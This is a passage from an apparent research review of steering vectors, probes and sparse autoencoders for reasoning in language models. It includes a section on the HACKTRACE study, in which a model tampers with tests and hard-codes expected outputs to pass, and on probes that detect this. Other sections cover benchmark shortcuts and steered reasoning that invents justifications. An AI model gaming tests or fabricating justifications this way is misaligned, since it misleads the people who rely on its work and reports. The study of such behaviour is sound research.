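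The reasoning questions included GSM8K and MGSM, its multilingual version. The memory questions included PopQA and the humanities part of C-Eval, a Chinese exam. MMLU-Pro contains both kinds, so GPT-4o scored each of its questions from 0 (memory) to 1 (reasoning), and the researchers split them at 0.5.

The two groups separated clearly in four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, across subjects and languages. Within MMLU-Pro, the rank correlation between readings along the direction and GPT-4o's scores was 0.84 in Llama 3 8B and 0.75 in Mistral 7B. Programming problems, which plausibly need both memory and reasoning, fell near the boundary between the groups.

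Hong and colleagues steered by adding a multiple of the mean difference to every token of the question. They used a positive multiple on reasoning benchmarks and a negative one on memory benchmarks, and tuned its size on separate questions. The table shows the accuracy gains in percentage points.

| | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2 9B | Mistral 7B | OLMo 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro, memory half | 7.2 | 12.6 | 5.8 | 5.6 |
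| PopQA | 2.2 | 1.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| C-Eval, humanities | 2.2 | 0.0 | 5.8 | 2.9 |
| MMLU-Pro, reasoning half | 9.3 | 15.5 | 0.9 | 5.2 |
| GSM8K | 4.1 | 1.6 | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| MGSM | 6.1 | 1.2 | 0.0 | 1.2 |

No result got worse, but most of the gains are small. The main results also compare steering with no steering rather than with random vectors. Gemma gained 12.6 points on one half of MMLU-Pro and 15.5 on the other, from steering in opposite directions, but at most 1.6 points on anything else. Better reasoning should have helped more on GSM8K. These models had no training to follow instructions, so steering may have improved how they handled MMLU-Pro's multiple-choice format.

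Hong and colleagues also examined 184 MMLU-Pro questions that Llama had answered wrongly and whose readings disagreed with GPT-4o's scores. Steering towards the side matching GPT-4o's scores raised accuracy from 0 to 21%. Accuracy could only rise, because every answer was wrong to begin with, and switching at random to another of the ten options would have given about 11%.

In one of these cases, Llama reasoned that a sound wave with four times the frequency travels at a quarter of the speed. When steered towards memory, it correctly explained that the speed does not depend on frequency. Hong and colleagues call the original error overthinking, but the corrected answer contains about as much reasoning as the wrong one.

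Their best evidence comes from GSM-Symbolic, which turns 100 GSM8K problems into templates and creates 50 versions of each by changing the numbers and other details. Steering towards reasoning improved accuracy on both the original and the altered problems. Steering towards memory reduced accuracy more on the altered problems, and a small amount of it slightly improved accuracy on the originals. Hong and colleagues infer that the models had memorised some of GSM8K. This fits the definition of a shortcut well, but almost any disturbance might reduce accuracy more on unfamiliar problems, so the experiment needs a comparison with random vectors.

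### The direction after further training

If the direction is a stable part of how a model works, it should survive further training. DiRL, a reinforcement learning method, relies on this stability because it computes the direction once and keeps it fixed throughout training. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (Nabi, 2026) tested the assumption in Qwen3-0.6B, using 200 maths problems and 200 factual questions of similar length.

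The mean difference separated the two groups perfectly. Nabi then repeated the measurement on a public version of the model trained with reinforcement learning on GSM8K. The new mean difference also separated the groups perfectly, but its cosine similarity with the old one averaged only 0.45 across the 28 layers and fell to 0.17 in a middle layer. Nabi concludes that training preserved the information but changed the direction that carries it.

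This objection to a fixed direction is weaker than it seems. Unrelated vectors with this many dimensions would have a similarity close to zero, so the old and new directions still overlap considerably. In the original model, the mean difference and the probe weights had a similarity of only about 0.75 in the middle layers, yet both separated the groups almost perfectly. When many directions work, finding a new one does not show that the old one has stopped working. Applying the old direction to the trained model would test this, but Nabi does not report doing so.

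The change also extended beyond reasoning and memory. At the last layer, activations for the same question before and after training had an average similarity of only 0.49. The experiment is a good reason to recheck a direction after training, but it covers one small model and includes no steering.

### Steering both ways on idioms

Idioms are a useful test because a model can recall their meanings from memory or infer them from context. For *Multilingual Idioms in Sentences and Conversations Across High-, Medium-, and Low-Resource Languages* (2026), Almheiri, Elbouardi and colleagues collected 2,278 idioms in 18 languages and dialects. They used Hong and colleagues' method to build one vector from MMLU-Pro and another from the idiom questions, then steered Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-4B in both directions on five tasks, some with context and one without.

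Steering towards memory raised average accuracy by 0.40 to 0.78 percentage points. Steering towards reasoning raised it by 0.36 to 0.41 points, a smaller gain in all four combinations of model and vector. Almheiri and colleagues suggest that remembered meanings give the model candidates to choose from when it reads the context, so memory and reasoning work together.

These gains are too small to support that account of idioms, though it is a sensible one. The researchers tried 15 layers in Llama and 17 in Qwen, and reported the best layer for each combination of language, task, vector and steering direction. The best of 15 random changes would usually look like an improvement too. The test has only about 100 idioms for many of the languages, so half a point is at most one answer. The study is better evidence that steering in either direction has little effect on a task where both abilities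 should matter.

### A type of question or a way of thinking

All three studies label the question rather than how the model answers it. A GSM8K problem counts as a reasoning question even if the model has memorised the solution. A direction built from these labels could therefore represent whether a question requires a calculation or a fact, without indicating whether the model is taking a shortcut.

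Nabi's baselines make reliance on shortcuts a serious possibility. A classifier that used only the words in the question separated the groups with an AUROC of 0.99. The mean difference also reached 0.99 in the earliest layers, before the model had done much processing. Length alone gave 0.66 after matching.

Hong and colleagues argue that superficial wording cannot explain their direction, because it separates questions across subjects, formats and languages. This rules out a few telltale English words as the explanation, but the direction could still be a more general representation of what the question asks for. The correlation with GPT-4o's scores does not rule this out either, because GPT-4o also judged only the questions.

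The steering results suggest that the direction is connected to the model's computation, but steering a representation of question type could also change the answer. Researchers could test whether the direction represents a way of thinking or only the type of question by holding question type fixed, which GSM-Symbolic makes possible. A model solves some problems only in their original form, which suggests recall, and solves others in nearly every version. If the direction represents a way of thinking, its readings should differ between these groups. None of the three studies makes this comparison, so for now it is safer to describe the direction as representing question type.

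### Judging an argument by its conclusion

A syllogism draws a conclusion from two premises, and it is valid if the conclusion must be true whenever the premises are. The argument "All flowers need water, and roses need water, so roses are flowers" is invalid, even though its conclusion is true. Language models often accept invalid arguments with true conclusions and often reject valid arguments with absurd ones.

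Maraia, Valentino and colleagues (2026), in *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models*, reduce this belief bias by making activations for ordinary arguments more like those for abstract ones. Their method has four steps:

1. They pair each argument with an abstract version, in which letters such as X and Y replace the nouns.
2. They run the model on the abstract versions and record the last token's activation at five or six middle layers.
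3. At each layer, they train a small network to take the activation for an ordinary argument and predict the activation for an abstract argument of the same validity. Training also pushes the prediction away from abstract arguments of the opposite validity.
4. For a new argument, the model runs once so that the networks can predict a target activation t. It then runs again while the researchers blend t into the activations, increasingly strongly towards the end of the argument.

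The blend replaces each activation h with

h + α(t − h)

where α is between 0 and 1. Ordinary steering adds the same αv to every input, but here both the direction and the size of the change depend on the argument. A later section considers whether this kind of flexibility explains why some interventions work when fixed vectors fail.

The researchers measure success by bias-penalised accuracy:

accuracy × (1 − |A − D|)

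A is the accuracy on arguments where validity and believability agree, and D is the accuracy where they disagree. If A is 95%, D is 65% and the two groups are equally large, the model's overall accuracy is 80% and its bias-penalised accuracy is 0.80 × 0.70 = 56%.

Maraia and colleagues summarise the gains in English as 16.5 to 43 percentage points. Their full results for six models show a wider range, from 17.6 points in Gemma 3 12B (79.4 to 97.0) to 65.9 in Mistral 7B (30.2 to 96.1). Much of the gain comes from removing the bias. In Qwen2.5-7B, bias-penalised accuracy rose by more than 40 points, but ordinary accuracy by only 15.

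Asking the models to reason step by step and ignore plausibility was much less effective and left Mistral at 34.3. The networks also worked in languages they had not been trained on. Average bias-penalised accuracy rose from 47.8 to 85.6 across six widely used languages, including Chinese and Russian, and from 52.0 to 68.4 across Bengali, Swahili and Telugu.

### Removing the content or supplying the verdict

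The steered models were 4–17% more accurate on ordinary English arguments than the unsteered models were on abstract ones. If steering only removed distracting content, as the phrase "abstract reasoning space" suggests, the steered models should have done no better than the unsteered models did on abstract arguments.

The extra accuracy probably comes from the validity labels used in training. Each network learned to produce an activation like that of an abstract argument that had the right validity and that the model had judged correctly. When the researchers trained separate networks for valid and invalid arguments and used the true label to choose between them, accuracy reached about 100% in the widely used languages. The target activation therefore largely determines the verdict, as did the question-specific directions that researchers built using the correct answers.

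The main method does not use the true label of a new argument, so its networks have to extract validity from the activations. A separate classifier could do this with about 95% accuracy in English. Validity and believability disagree in half the arguments, so even if all the classifier's errors were among those, it was right on about 90% of them. This is good evidence that the activations contain information about validity that the models often fail to use.

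The result from Maraia and colleagues is not evidence of a linear representation, because their networks and classifier are both nonlinear and they do not compare their method with a fixed vector. The arguments also use only 24 logical forms. The researchers balanced their training and test sets by validity, not by form, so the networks had probably seen every form during training. Holding some forms out would show whether the networks had learned something more general. The intervention reduced accuracy on factual exam subjects more than on formal logic, as we would expect if it suppresses content that factual questions need.

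### Satisfying the grader

The best results for detecting shortcuts from activations come from code. In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied reward hacking, in which a model earns a good score without doing the intended task. They had Qwen3-8B write programs for competition problems, with up to three rounds of testing and revision. The model could edit the tests in one setting and only read them in the other. GPT-5.4 judged most of the 173,561 attempts, and a simple rule labelled the rest.

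In the study, a shortcut counts as attempted if the final files show tampering with the tests, hard-coded outputs, special treatment of the visible examples, or some other way around the evaluation. To count as successful, it must also pass the visible tests and fail a hidden set.

The main probe gives each token a linear score based on the token's activations at two layers, then averages the eight highest scores. The table shows how well this probe and other detectors identified attempted shortcuts on new problems. The AUROCs compare only attempts at the same problem, to control for difficulty.

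| | All problems | Editable tests | Read-only tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words in the final files | 0.953 | 0.946 | 0.967 |
| 22 features of the final files | 0.985 | 0.991 | 0.973 |
| Activations | 0.987 | 0.981 | 0.997 |
| Activations and the 22 features | 0.997 | 0.996 | 0.999 |

Attempted shortcuts are clearly decodable from activations, but most can also be detected from the code itself. The 22 code features, such as edits to the tests and expected outputs copied into the program, predict shortcuts as well as the activations do overall, and better when the model can edit the tests. These features have an advantage because GPT-5.4 was also given the comparison of the original and edited tests. The activations still add information, since they are more accurate when the tests are read-only, and combining them with the features works best in both settings.

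A probe can read the activations before the code is complete, and its AUROC was already 0.92 halfway through the final round. However, the model may have written much of the telltale code by then, and the researchers compare the probe with another activation probe rather than with a classifier that reads the same unfinished code.

The choice of label had a large effect. When Jiang and colleagues trained simpler linear probes on successful shortcuts, the AUROC for detecting attempted shortcuts was only 0.30 on tasks with editable tests. The probes had learned to classify failed attempts as honest, and ranked most shortcuts below honest solutions.

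Some of this was also arguably not cheating. The prompts told the model to pass the tests "by any means necessary", and the read-only version explicitly allowed it to print the expected outputs. Without this permission, the model still often took shortcuts when it could edit the tests (19.5% of attempts), but rarely when it could not (37 of 4,000). The probe's AUROC was 0.978 in both cases, so its performance does not depend on the permissive prompt. However, the probe may detect that the model is writing a certain kind of code rather than that it intends to deceive.

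Jiang and colleagues also used the probe as a penalty during reinforcement learning. With a strong penalty, the share of passing solutions that cheated fell from 85% to 1.5%, and honest passing solutions rose from 8% to 31% of attempts. A penalty based on the words in the files failed because the model learned to avoid those words. An activation probe that played no part in that training still flagged 96% of the resulting shortcuts. But the model did not learn to evade a penalty based on the 22 features either, so the results show an advantage for activations only over the word-based detector. None of these experiments changed the activations along the probe's direction, so they don't show whether doing so would make the model more honest.

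### Shortcuts that the text does not show

Activations would be most useful for finding shortcuts that leave no trace in the text. Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, created such cases by training models on maths problems whose "problem ID" was the correct answer. The ID is a known cause of the shortcut, like the planted hints in the studies of honesty. The researchers replaced the ID with a wrong answer and counted a solution as a shortcut if the model then failed.

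Wang and colleagues detected these shortcuts by cutting the chain of thought short at several points and making the model answer immediately. A model that copies the ID can give the expected answer long before its written reasoning supports it. In one maths test, this method reached an F1 score (a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms) of nearly 1, while a language model that read the full chain levelled off at about 0.7. The method does not use activations, but its labels would suit training a probe because they depend on what caused the answer rather than how the text looks.

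### How common these shortcuts are

Models also take shortcuts on science benchmarks that grade only the final answer. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) had a panel of language models look for solutions that guess, search or recall where the problem calls for a derivation. The panel flagged 2.2% of solutions to easy problems, 28.3% of solutions to competition problems, and 37.4% of solutions to Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions. Among correct answers to the harder problems, it flagged from 8.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 44.1% for the much older GPT-4.1. Most of the flagged physics solutions guessed a formula and most of the flagged chemistry solutions guessed an answer, often from memory, so recall overlaps here with shortcuts aimed at the grader.

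These figures include some methods that are not shortcuts in the sense used here. In one problem, the model had to find six consecutive primes with a given product. It took the sixth root of the product, searched nearby primes and found six that multiplied to the right number. Ren and colleagues count this as a hack because it bypasses the intended number theory. But a number has only one factorisation into primes, so multiplying the six primes proves the answer, and the same method would work for other products of this kind.

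The panel's accuracy also adds uncertainty. It caught 61% of the hacked solutions that experts had identified and wrongly flagged 17% of the clean ones. Ren and colleagues call their rates lower bounds because the panel missed so many hacked solutions, but misses outnumber false alarms only when hacking is common. If 10 of 100 solutions were hacked, the panel would flag about 21 at these error rates. The very low rate on easy problems shows that false alarms are much rarer there, so the error rates vary with the problems, and the true totals could be higher or lower than reported.

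The rise with difficulty is more convincing than the exact percentages. A prompting experiment also supports the idea that shortcuts inflate scores. Ren and colleagues told three leading models to avoid shortcuts and allowed them to decline a problem. Under the strictest prompt, accuracy fell from 41.5% to 33.3%, while the share of answers that were correct and not flagged fell only from 34.7% to 31.3%. More than half of the lost accuracy therefore came from a drop in correct answers that the panel flagged for shortcuts, although the same panel judged the answers in both conditions.

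## Deliberation

Deliberation can mean the amount of reasoning a model writes, the moves it makes, or the effect of the reasoning on the answer. The first two are close to concrete features, because a reader can count the tokens in a chain of thought and identify moves such as backtracking, expressing doubt or checking a result. But the text alone does not show whether the reasoning changed the answer. A model might write 2,000 tokens and say "wait" ten times, then give the answer it would have given immediately.

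### Predicting the length

Sheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models*, tested whether a model's activations just before it starts reasoning indicate how long it will reason. They used QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, and several smaller models that DeepSeek had trained to imitate the output of its large reasoning model R1. The questions came from MATH, which sorts them into five levels of difficulty. A linear probe at the token that opens the reasoning predicted the number of reasoning tokens with a correlation above 0.8 in models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters.

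Sheng and colleagues conclude that the models plan the length of their reasoning in advance. But harder questions take longer, so the probe may only be detecting difficulty, as probes for correctness can. To support the claim about planning, the probe would need to predict differences in length between equally hard questions, which the main experiments do not test.

The steering vectors also come from difficulty. For each level i from 2 to 5, the vector is

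rᵢ = μᵢ − μ₁

where μᵢ is the mean activation for questions at that level. The four vectors have cosine similarities of about 0.99 at the layer where they agree best, and they get longer as the questions get harder. Some of this agreement is built in, because all four subtract the same μ₁, so anything unusual about the easiest questions appears in every vector. Comparing neighbouring levels, such as μ₃ − μ₂ and μ₅ − μ₄, would be a stricter test.

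The researchers averaged the four vectors and added λ times the average at every layer and token. The table shows the number of reasoning tokens and the accuracy on GPQA.

| | λ = −0.2 | λ = −0.1 | No steering | λ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 1,022 (5.7%) | 5,251 (22.3%) | 6,998 (33.9%) | 8,380 (40.3%) |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 886 (15.4%) | 3,910 (23.2%) | 6,366 (50.8%) | 5,137 (50.2%) |
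| QwQ-32B | 6,490 (48.4%) | 7,368 (59.4%) | 8,088 (60.6%) | 9,863 (55.9%) |

Negative steering shortened the reasoning in all three models. In the 7B model, accuracy also fell far below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so the steered model probably often failed to give a usable answer. Positive steering lengthened the reasoning in two models but shortened it in the 14B model. On three maths benchmarks, a moderate positive λ raised average accuracy by 0.5 to 2.4 percentage points. The largest single gain was 5.8 points on the 2024 AIME competition, or 14 more correct answers in 240 attempts.

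The vector works at least partly through the special token that ends the reasoning. Steering towards harder questions lowers that token's score and affects random tokens much less. To test whether this explains the whole effect, Sheng and colleagues changed the score directly. When they doubled it in the 7B model, the reasoning shrank to about 1,000 tokens, but the answer that followed grew from 386 tokens to 5,795, as if the reasoning had moved there. Accuracy fell from 92% to 56%. They infer that the vector does more than change when the model stops reasoning. But doubling the score is crude, and adding a small constant would be a fairer comparison. The direction could still represent difficulty and affect length only as a consequence.

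### Where a single shift falls short

Adding the same vector to every activation shifts their mean but not their spread. Suppose readings along one direction are −4, 0 and 4 for verbose reasoning, and 9, 10 and 11 for concise reasoning. The difference in means is 10, and adding it to the verbose readings gives 6, 10 and 14. Their mean now matches the concise mean, but two of the three readings are outside the concise range.

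Li, Bergner and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Large Reasoning Models towards Concise Reasoning via Flow Matching*, replace the shift with a learned path for each activation. Their method, FlowSteer, pairs a verbose activation x₀ with a concise one x₁ and considers the points between them:

xₜ = (1 − t)x₀ + t x₁

A small network learns to predict the step x₁ − x₀ from xₜ and t. When the language model runs, FlowSteer starts at the current activation and follows the network's predictions from t = 0 to t = 1, so the change depends on the starting point. Li and colleagues compared it with SEAL, an earlier method that adds one mean-difference vector. Both methods change activations at the same layer at every paragraph break.

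On average, FlowSteer brought activations 5.4 times closer to the concise ones than SEAL did. This is unsurprising, because the researchers trained the network to produce that match and measured it on the same set of problems. FlowSteer's effect on behaviour is more informative. The table gives average accuracy and length in tokens on five maths and coding benchmarks.

| | No steering | SEAL (one vector) | FlowSteer |
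|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 44.2% (6,936) | 56.5% (5,341) | 58.0% (5,083) |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 68.5% (5,327) | 73.1% (4,605) | 74.5% (4,181) |
| QwQ-32B | 81.4% (5,446) | 82.4% (5,072) | 87.1% (4,922) |

In the two smaller models, the single vector produces most of the gain in accuracy. In QwQ it produces little of the gain, but FlowSteer's whole advantage there comes from two small competitions, where it solved five more of 30 problems and three more of 40 in a single run. A uniform shift produces much of the practical benefit, even though it describes the difference between verbose and concise activations poorly.

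Some of the improvement may not come from better reasoning. On AIME, Li and colleagues capped every answer at 15,000 tokens, and the unsteered 1.5B model averaged 13,807. It must often have reached the limit before answering, so any method that shortened its output would have helped.

### Backtracking and doubt

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, built vectors for particular reasoning moves. They collected 500 reasoning chains from distilled R1 models and had GPT-4o label the passages. In an example about a riddle whose subject has cities but no houses (a map), GPT-4o labelled "That might be a stretch, though" as uncertainty. It used the label backtracking for a sentence that begins with "Wait" and proposes a new interpretation.

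For each move, the vector is the mean activation over the passages with that label minus the mean over the full dataset. The first mean includes the token just before each passage, so that the vector also captures the point where the model switches to the move. Venhoff and colleagues then estimated how much adding the vector at each layer would change the model's next-token predictions, and chose the layer with the largest effect. They excluded early layers where the vectors closely resembled the model's initial vectors for individual tokens, since steering there might only promote particular words.

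They tested the vectors on 50 new tasks in three models. Adding the backtracking vector increased the share of the text that GPT-4o labelled as backtracking, and subtracting it reduced that share. The vectors for uncertainty and for testing examples had similar effects on those behaviours. The backtracking and uncertainty vectors were moderately similar, as we would expect if models often express doubt before they change their approach.

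The results show that vectors can control visible reasoning moves such as backtracking, much as they can control sentiment. Venhoff and colleagues do not measure whether the extra backtracking was justified or improved the answers. A vector that mostly made the model write "Wait" could also score well, because GPT-4o judged only the text.

### When to make each move

The same group's follow-up, *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2025), comes closer to testing whether the moves help. It compares reasoning models with their base models. The group sorted the sentences in each reasoning model's chains into 5 to 15 kinds, such as checking a result or setting a subgoal. They then optimised one vector for each kind, so that adding it in the base model made that model more likely to write what the reasoning model would write next.

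A hybrid of the two models then solves new problems, one token at a time:

1. Both models predict the next token.
2. If they agree, the hybrid writes that token.
3. If they disagree, the reasoning model's activation determines which kind of step is due. The base model continues with the vector for that kind added, at a strength set by a small network.

The measure of success is the share of the gap in accuracy that the hybrid closes:

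recovery = (hybrid − base) / (reasoning model − base)

On one maths benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model scored 61.1%, the reasoning model 95.8% and the hybrid 81.8%, so the hybrid recovered about 60% of the gap. Across three maths benchmarks, recovery averaged 76% for four models trained by reinforcement learning, with steering on about 5–12% of tokens. The reported average for distilled models is 11%, but this seems to include QwQ, whose training combined both methods. The four purely distilled models average about 8%.

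Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use reasoning skills it already has, while distillation teaches it new ones. They acknowledge that the figure for distilled models could instead be low because they failed to find good vectors.

Unlike most steering studies, this one includes thorough controls. In the two pairs of models tested, steering with random vectors of the same length made the base model worse, and choosing the kind of step at random cut recovery from about 77% to 20–28%. The improvement therefore depends on both the directions and the choice between them.

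However, the hybrid gets a lot of help, because the reasoning model runs alongside it and marks every token on which the two differ. Venhoff and colleagues argue that so few vectors, used so rarely, could not carry enough information to dictate the answers. But forty choices among ten vectors can encode about 130 bits, far more than a numerical answer needs. The rarity of the steering therefore doesn't rule out that the vectors encode the answers, though this is unlikely because nothing in the training encourages it.

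The hybrid shows that a fixed vector can improve reasoning when the reasoning model's activations determine when to apply it. This timing information changes from token to token, so it is not part of any one steering vector.

### Sparse autoencoders and cue words

Many searches for reasoning features use a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each activation x as a sum of learned features:

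x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Each dᵢ is a fixed direction, fᵢ is the strength of that feature on the current token, and b is a constant vector. There may be 16,384 features, but training penalises large values of f, so only a few are active at once. Researchers can read the texts that activate a feature most strongly and try to name it. In the follow-up study, Venhoff and colleagues used a much smaller version to sort sentences into kinds.

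To find features for reasoning, researchers usually compare reasoning text with ordinary text and select the features that are more active on the reasoning. But reasoning text also contains more words such as "wait", "therefore" and "let's". Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, argue that the penalty favours such cue words over the reasoning itself. They model an activation from reasoning text as

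h = a v₁ + b g

where v₁ is the direction of a stable cue and g is variation spread over many other directions. The variation stands for the many ways to phrase and organise the same reasoning.

In this idealised model, the penalty reduces every coordinate by a fixed amount and sets small ones to zero. Suppose the cue has a strength of 1, and the varied part has a typical length of 1 spread over 100 directions, so its typical strength in each direction is 0.1. If the penalty removes 0.3 from every coordinate, the cue keeps a strength of 0.7, while a coordinate of the varied part exceeds 0.3 only about three times in a thousand. Ma and colleagues' theorem implies that less than 0.3% of the varied part's squared length survives on average.

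The theorem shows how a sparse autoencoder could miss reasoning that has no stable direction. It is not evidence about whether reasoning has one, because it assumes there is none. A stable direction for sound deduction would survive the penalty, as the cue does. Ma and colleagues present the theory only as motivation for their experiments.

### Testing the candidate features

Ma and colleagues require a genuine reasoning feature to meet three criteria:

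1. It is much more active on text that involves reasoning than on other text.
2. It does not respond to ordinary text merely because that text contains phrases common in reasoning.
3. It stays active when someone rewrites the reasoning in different words without changing the logic.

They studied 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, and selected the 100 features in each that best separated reasoning from general web text. To test the second criterion, they inserted a few of the words that most strongly activated each feature into 64-token passages of web text. They tried several ways of inserting the words, including in short phrases and with their usual context, and recorded the largest effect.

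The inserted words raised the activation by a statistically significant amount in 45–90% of the candidates, depending on the combination, but these figures include small effects. In the main results, which cover 14 of the combinations, 23–66% of candidates showed large effects. Some response is reasonable, since adding "therefore" to a passage makes it look slightly more like an argument. But the average effect of the inserted words, measured in standard deviations, was similar in size to the difference between real reasoning and web text. A feature that tracked reasoning should not respond so strongly to a few stray words.

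Ma and colleagues gave 248 of the remaining features a harder test. Gemini 3 Pro proposed what each feature detected, then tried to break its connection with reasoning by writing ordinary text that should activate the feature and paraphrases of real reasoning that should not. Ordinary text counted if it produced at least half the feature's highest activation on reasoning samples, and a paraphrase counted if it produced less than 5% of that maximum. Gemini had up to ten rounds to find three examples of each type.

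None of the 248 features passed. Many responded to openings such as "Let's break down", and others to the formal style of "We are given". This is strong evidence against naming a feature after the texts that activate it most. It is less clear how unusual the failures are, because the main experiments do not run the same test on features for concrete properties. A feature for French or for praise might also fail if a capable model had ten rounds to find exceptions.

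In the study's steering experiment, Ma and colleagues strengthened three features in one model, one at a time, to twice their highest normal activation. Accuracy on GPQA fell from 37.9% to between 13.6% and 33.3%. Scores below the guessing rate suggest that steering this strong damaged the model in general, so the result does not show what the features represent.

### Cue words in a mean difference

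A mean-difference vector is computed without a sparsity penalty, so Ma and colleagues' theorem does not apply to it. It can still pick up cue words, because in their simplified model the varied part g averages to zero over many examples, and subtracting the means leaves only the cue. If reasoning does have a stable direction, the mean difference will be a mix of that direction and the cue.

The failure of individual features therefore does not show that the backtracking vector is only a vector for "Wait". Ma and colleagues leave open that reasoning is spread over many features or represented nonlinearly, and a mean difference can combine many features. Steering that increases visible backtracking doesn't show that the vector represents more than "Wait" either, because a vector for "Wait" alone could have the same effect.

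Researchers could apply both of Ma and colleagues' tests to the vector by inserting "Wait" where the argument continues and by rewriting real changes of approach without the words that usually signal them. If the vector represents backtracking, activations along it should be high in the rewritten passages and low after the inserted "Wait".

### Decisions before the reasoning begins

A model might settle on an answer before it starts a long deliberation. *Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) studied this with decisions about whether to call a tool, such as a weather service. The study used two small reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, and two benchmarks, When2Call and BFCL. Just before the first reasoning token, a linear probe predicted the later decision with an AUROC above 0.90 in all four combinations of model and benchmark, and above 0.95 in three.

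As with Kumaran's probe for withdrawn answers, this does not show that the model has already decided. Each prompt lists the available tools, and the right choice depends largely on whether one of them suits the request. The probe's AUROC also dipped about 5% of the way through the reasoning and returned almost to 1 by the end, so the signal was not a fixed commitment.

To test for a causal effect, the researchers added or subtracted the mean difference between activations that preceded a tool call and those that did not. They report that this intervention reversed between 7% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model and benchmark. The table shows results at the strongest setting, with each figure based on 100 questions.

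| | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-4B, reasoning off | GLM-Z1-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| When2Call, steered away from a call | 49% | 18% | 11% |
| When2Call, steered towards a call | 62% | 29% | 21% |
| BFCL, steered away from a call | 26% | 20% | 58% |
| BFCL, steered towards a call | 53% | 27% | 79% |

Vectors of similar size from an unrelated true-or-false task reversed no decisions, so the effect depends on the direction. But the researchers kept adding the vector while the model reasoned and while it decided. The experiment therefore shows that the direction influences the decision, but doesn't show whether the model's state before reasoning influences it too. Steering only up to the first reasoning token would test that.

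Steering reversed fewer of Qwen's decisions in all four tests with reasoning switched off, which suggests that the reasoning contributes to the decision. If the decision were fixed in advance and the reasoning had no effect on it, steering should have worked about as well without reasoning. The model may reason its way to the new decision under the vector's influence, but reasoning also gives the vector more tokens to act on.

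The steered reasoning often contained invented support for the new decision. In one case, a user asked Qwen to play the song "Baby Shark" when its only tool was for setting the volume. Without steering, Qwen responded that it couldn't play music. With steering, its reasoning mentioned the mismatch but then concluded that it should set the volume to 100. In the When2Call test where Qwen was steered towards a tool call, two AI judges agreed on how to classify 58 of the reversed decisions, and they found invented facts, settings or intentions in 53 of these.

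### Reasoning after the answer is predictable

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) examined when the final answer becomes predictable in two much larger models, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B. They call reasoning performative if the model is already confident of its answer but keeps writing as though it were still working it out. At each point in a chain of thought, they tried to predict the final answer in three ways: using a probe on the activations, interrupting the model and making it answer, and asking another language model whether the text so far had indicated an answer.

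Ordinary linear probes on single tokens performed near chance. The probe that worked learns which tokens to weight most heavily, then combines their activations. The answer is therefore available from the chain as a whole, but a fixed linear probe cannot read it from an arbitrary token. This weighs against any claim that one direction works at every position.

On MMLU, the probe and the forced answers were accurate almost from the start, well before the text indicated an answer. On the harder GPQA questions, all three methods started with low accuracy and improved together. Boppana and colleagues compared how fast accuracy rose along the chain for the probe and for the model that reads the text. For DeepSeek-R1, the rates differed by 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA. For GPT-OSS, they differed by 0.435 and 0.227, so the contrast between the benchmarks was smaller and some of its reasoning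 on GPQA also looked performative.

An early answer may be only a first guess, and checking a guess is useful if the check could change the answer. In an example from Boppana and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 was given a question about the output of a line of Python. It first favoured the Python 2 answer, and the probe's confidence in that answer reached about 90%. At step 38 the model corrected the version to Python 3 and changed its answer. If 90% confidence counted as a settled decision, the reasoning that led to this change would be classified as theatre.

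Boppana and colleagues also tested whether backtracking, sudden realisations and reconsiderations reflect real uncertainty. In 215 of 522 MMLU chains, the probe's confidence started at 90% or more and never fell below it. These moves made up 2.0% of steps in the confident chains and 4.5% in the others. The researchers conclude that the moves reflect real uncertainty when they appear. The moves are associated with lower confidence, but they were still almost half as frequent in the confident chains as in the others, so at least some of them probably occurred without real doubt.

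The moves also did not consistently coincide with changes in the probe's prediction. On MMLU, DeepSeek-R1 was twice as likely to reconsider soon after a change as at other times, but this did not hold on GPQA. In GPT-OSS, the moves tended to come before the changes. The results depended heavily on how the researchers defined a change and how many steps they allowed between a change and a move.

Whether the reasoning is a performance matters less for saving computation. When Boppana and colleagues stopped DeepSeek-R1 as soon as the probe reached 95% confidence, they saved 68% of the tokens on MMLU and kept 97% of the original accuracy. On GPQA, an 80% threshold saved half the tokens and kept the same share of accuracy.

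### When more reasoning makes the answer worse

Extra reasoning can waste tokens, and it can also lead a model away from a correct answer. In *Thinking Past the Answer*, Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026) distinguish two kinds of overthinking that occur after a model reaches the right answer. In verbose overthinking, the model keeps that answer while it writes more, and in harmful overthinking, it abandons it. They cut each chain of reasoning after every step and made the model answer from what it had written so far. They then compared the usual final answer with the result of stopping at the first point where the forced answer was correct.

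| | Usual accuracy | Stopping at the first correct answer | Average steps, usual and stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, GPQA | 55.8% | 77.9% | 125.5 and 28.9 |
| Qwen3, AIME 2025 | 58.3% | 91.7% | 372.5 and 29.9 |
| InternS1, GPQA | 64.4% | 84.7% | 177.1 and 30.9 |
| InternS1, AIME 2025 | 38.9% | 72.2% | 514.2 and 144.9 |

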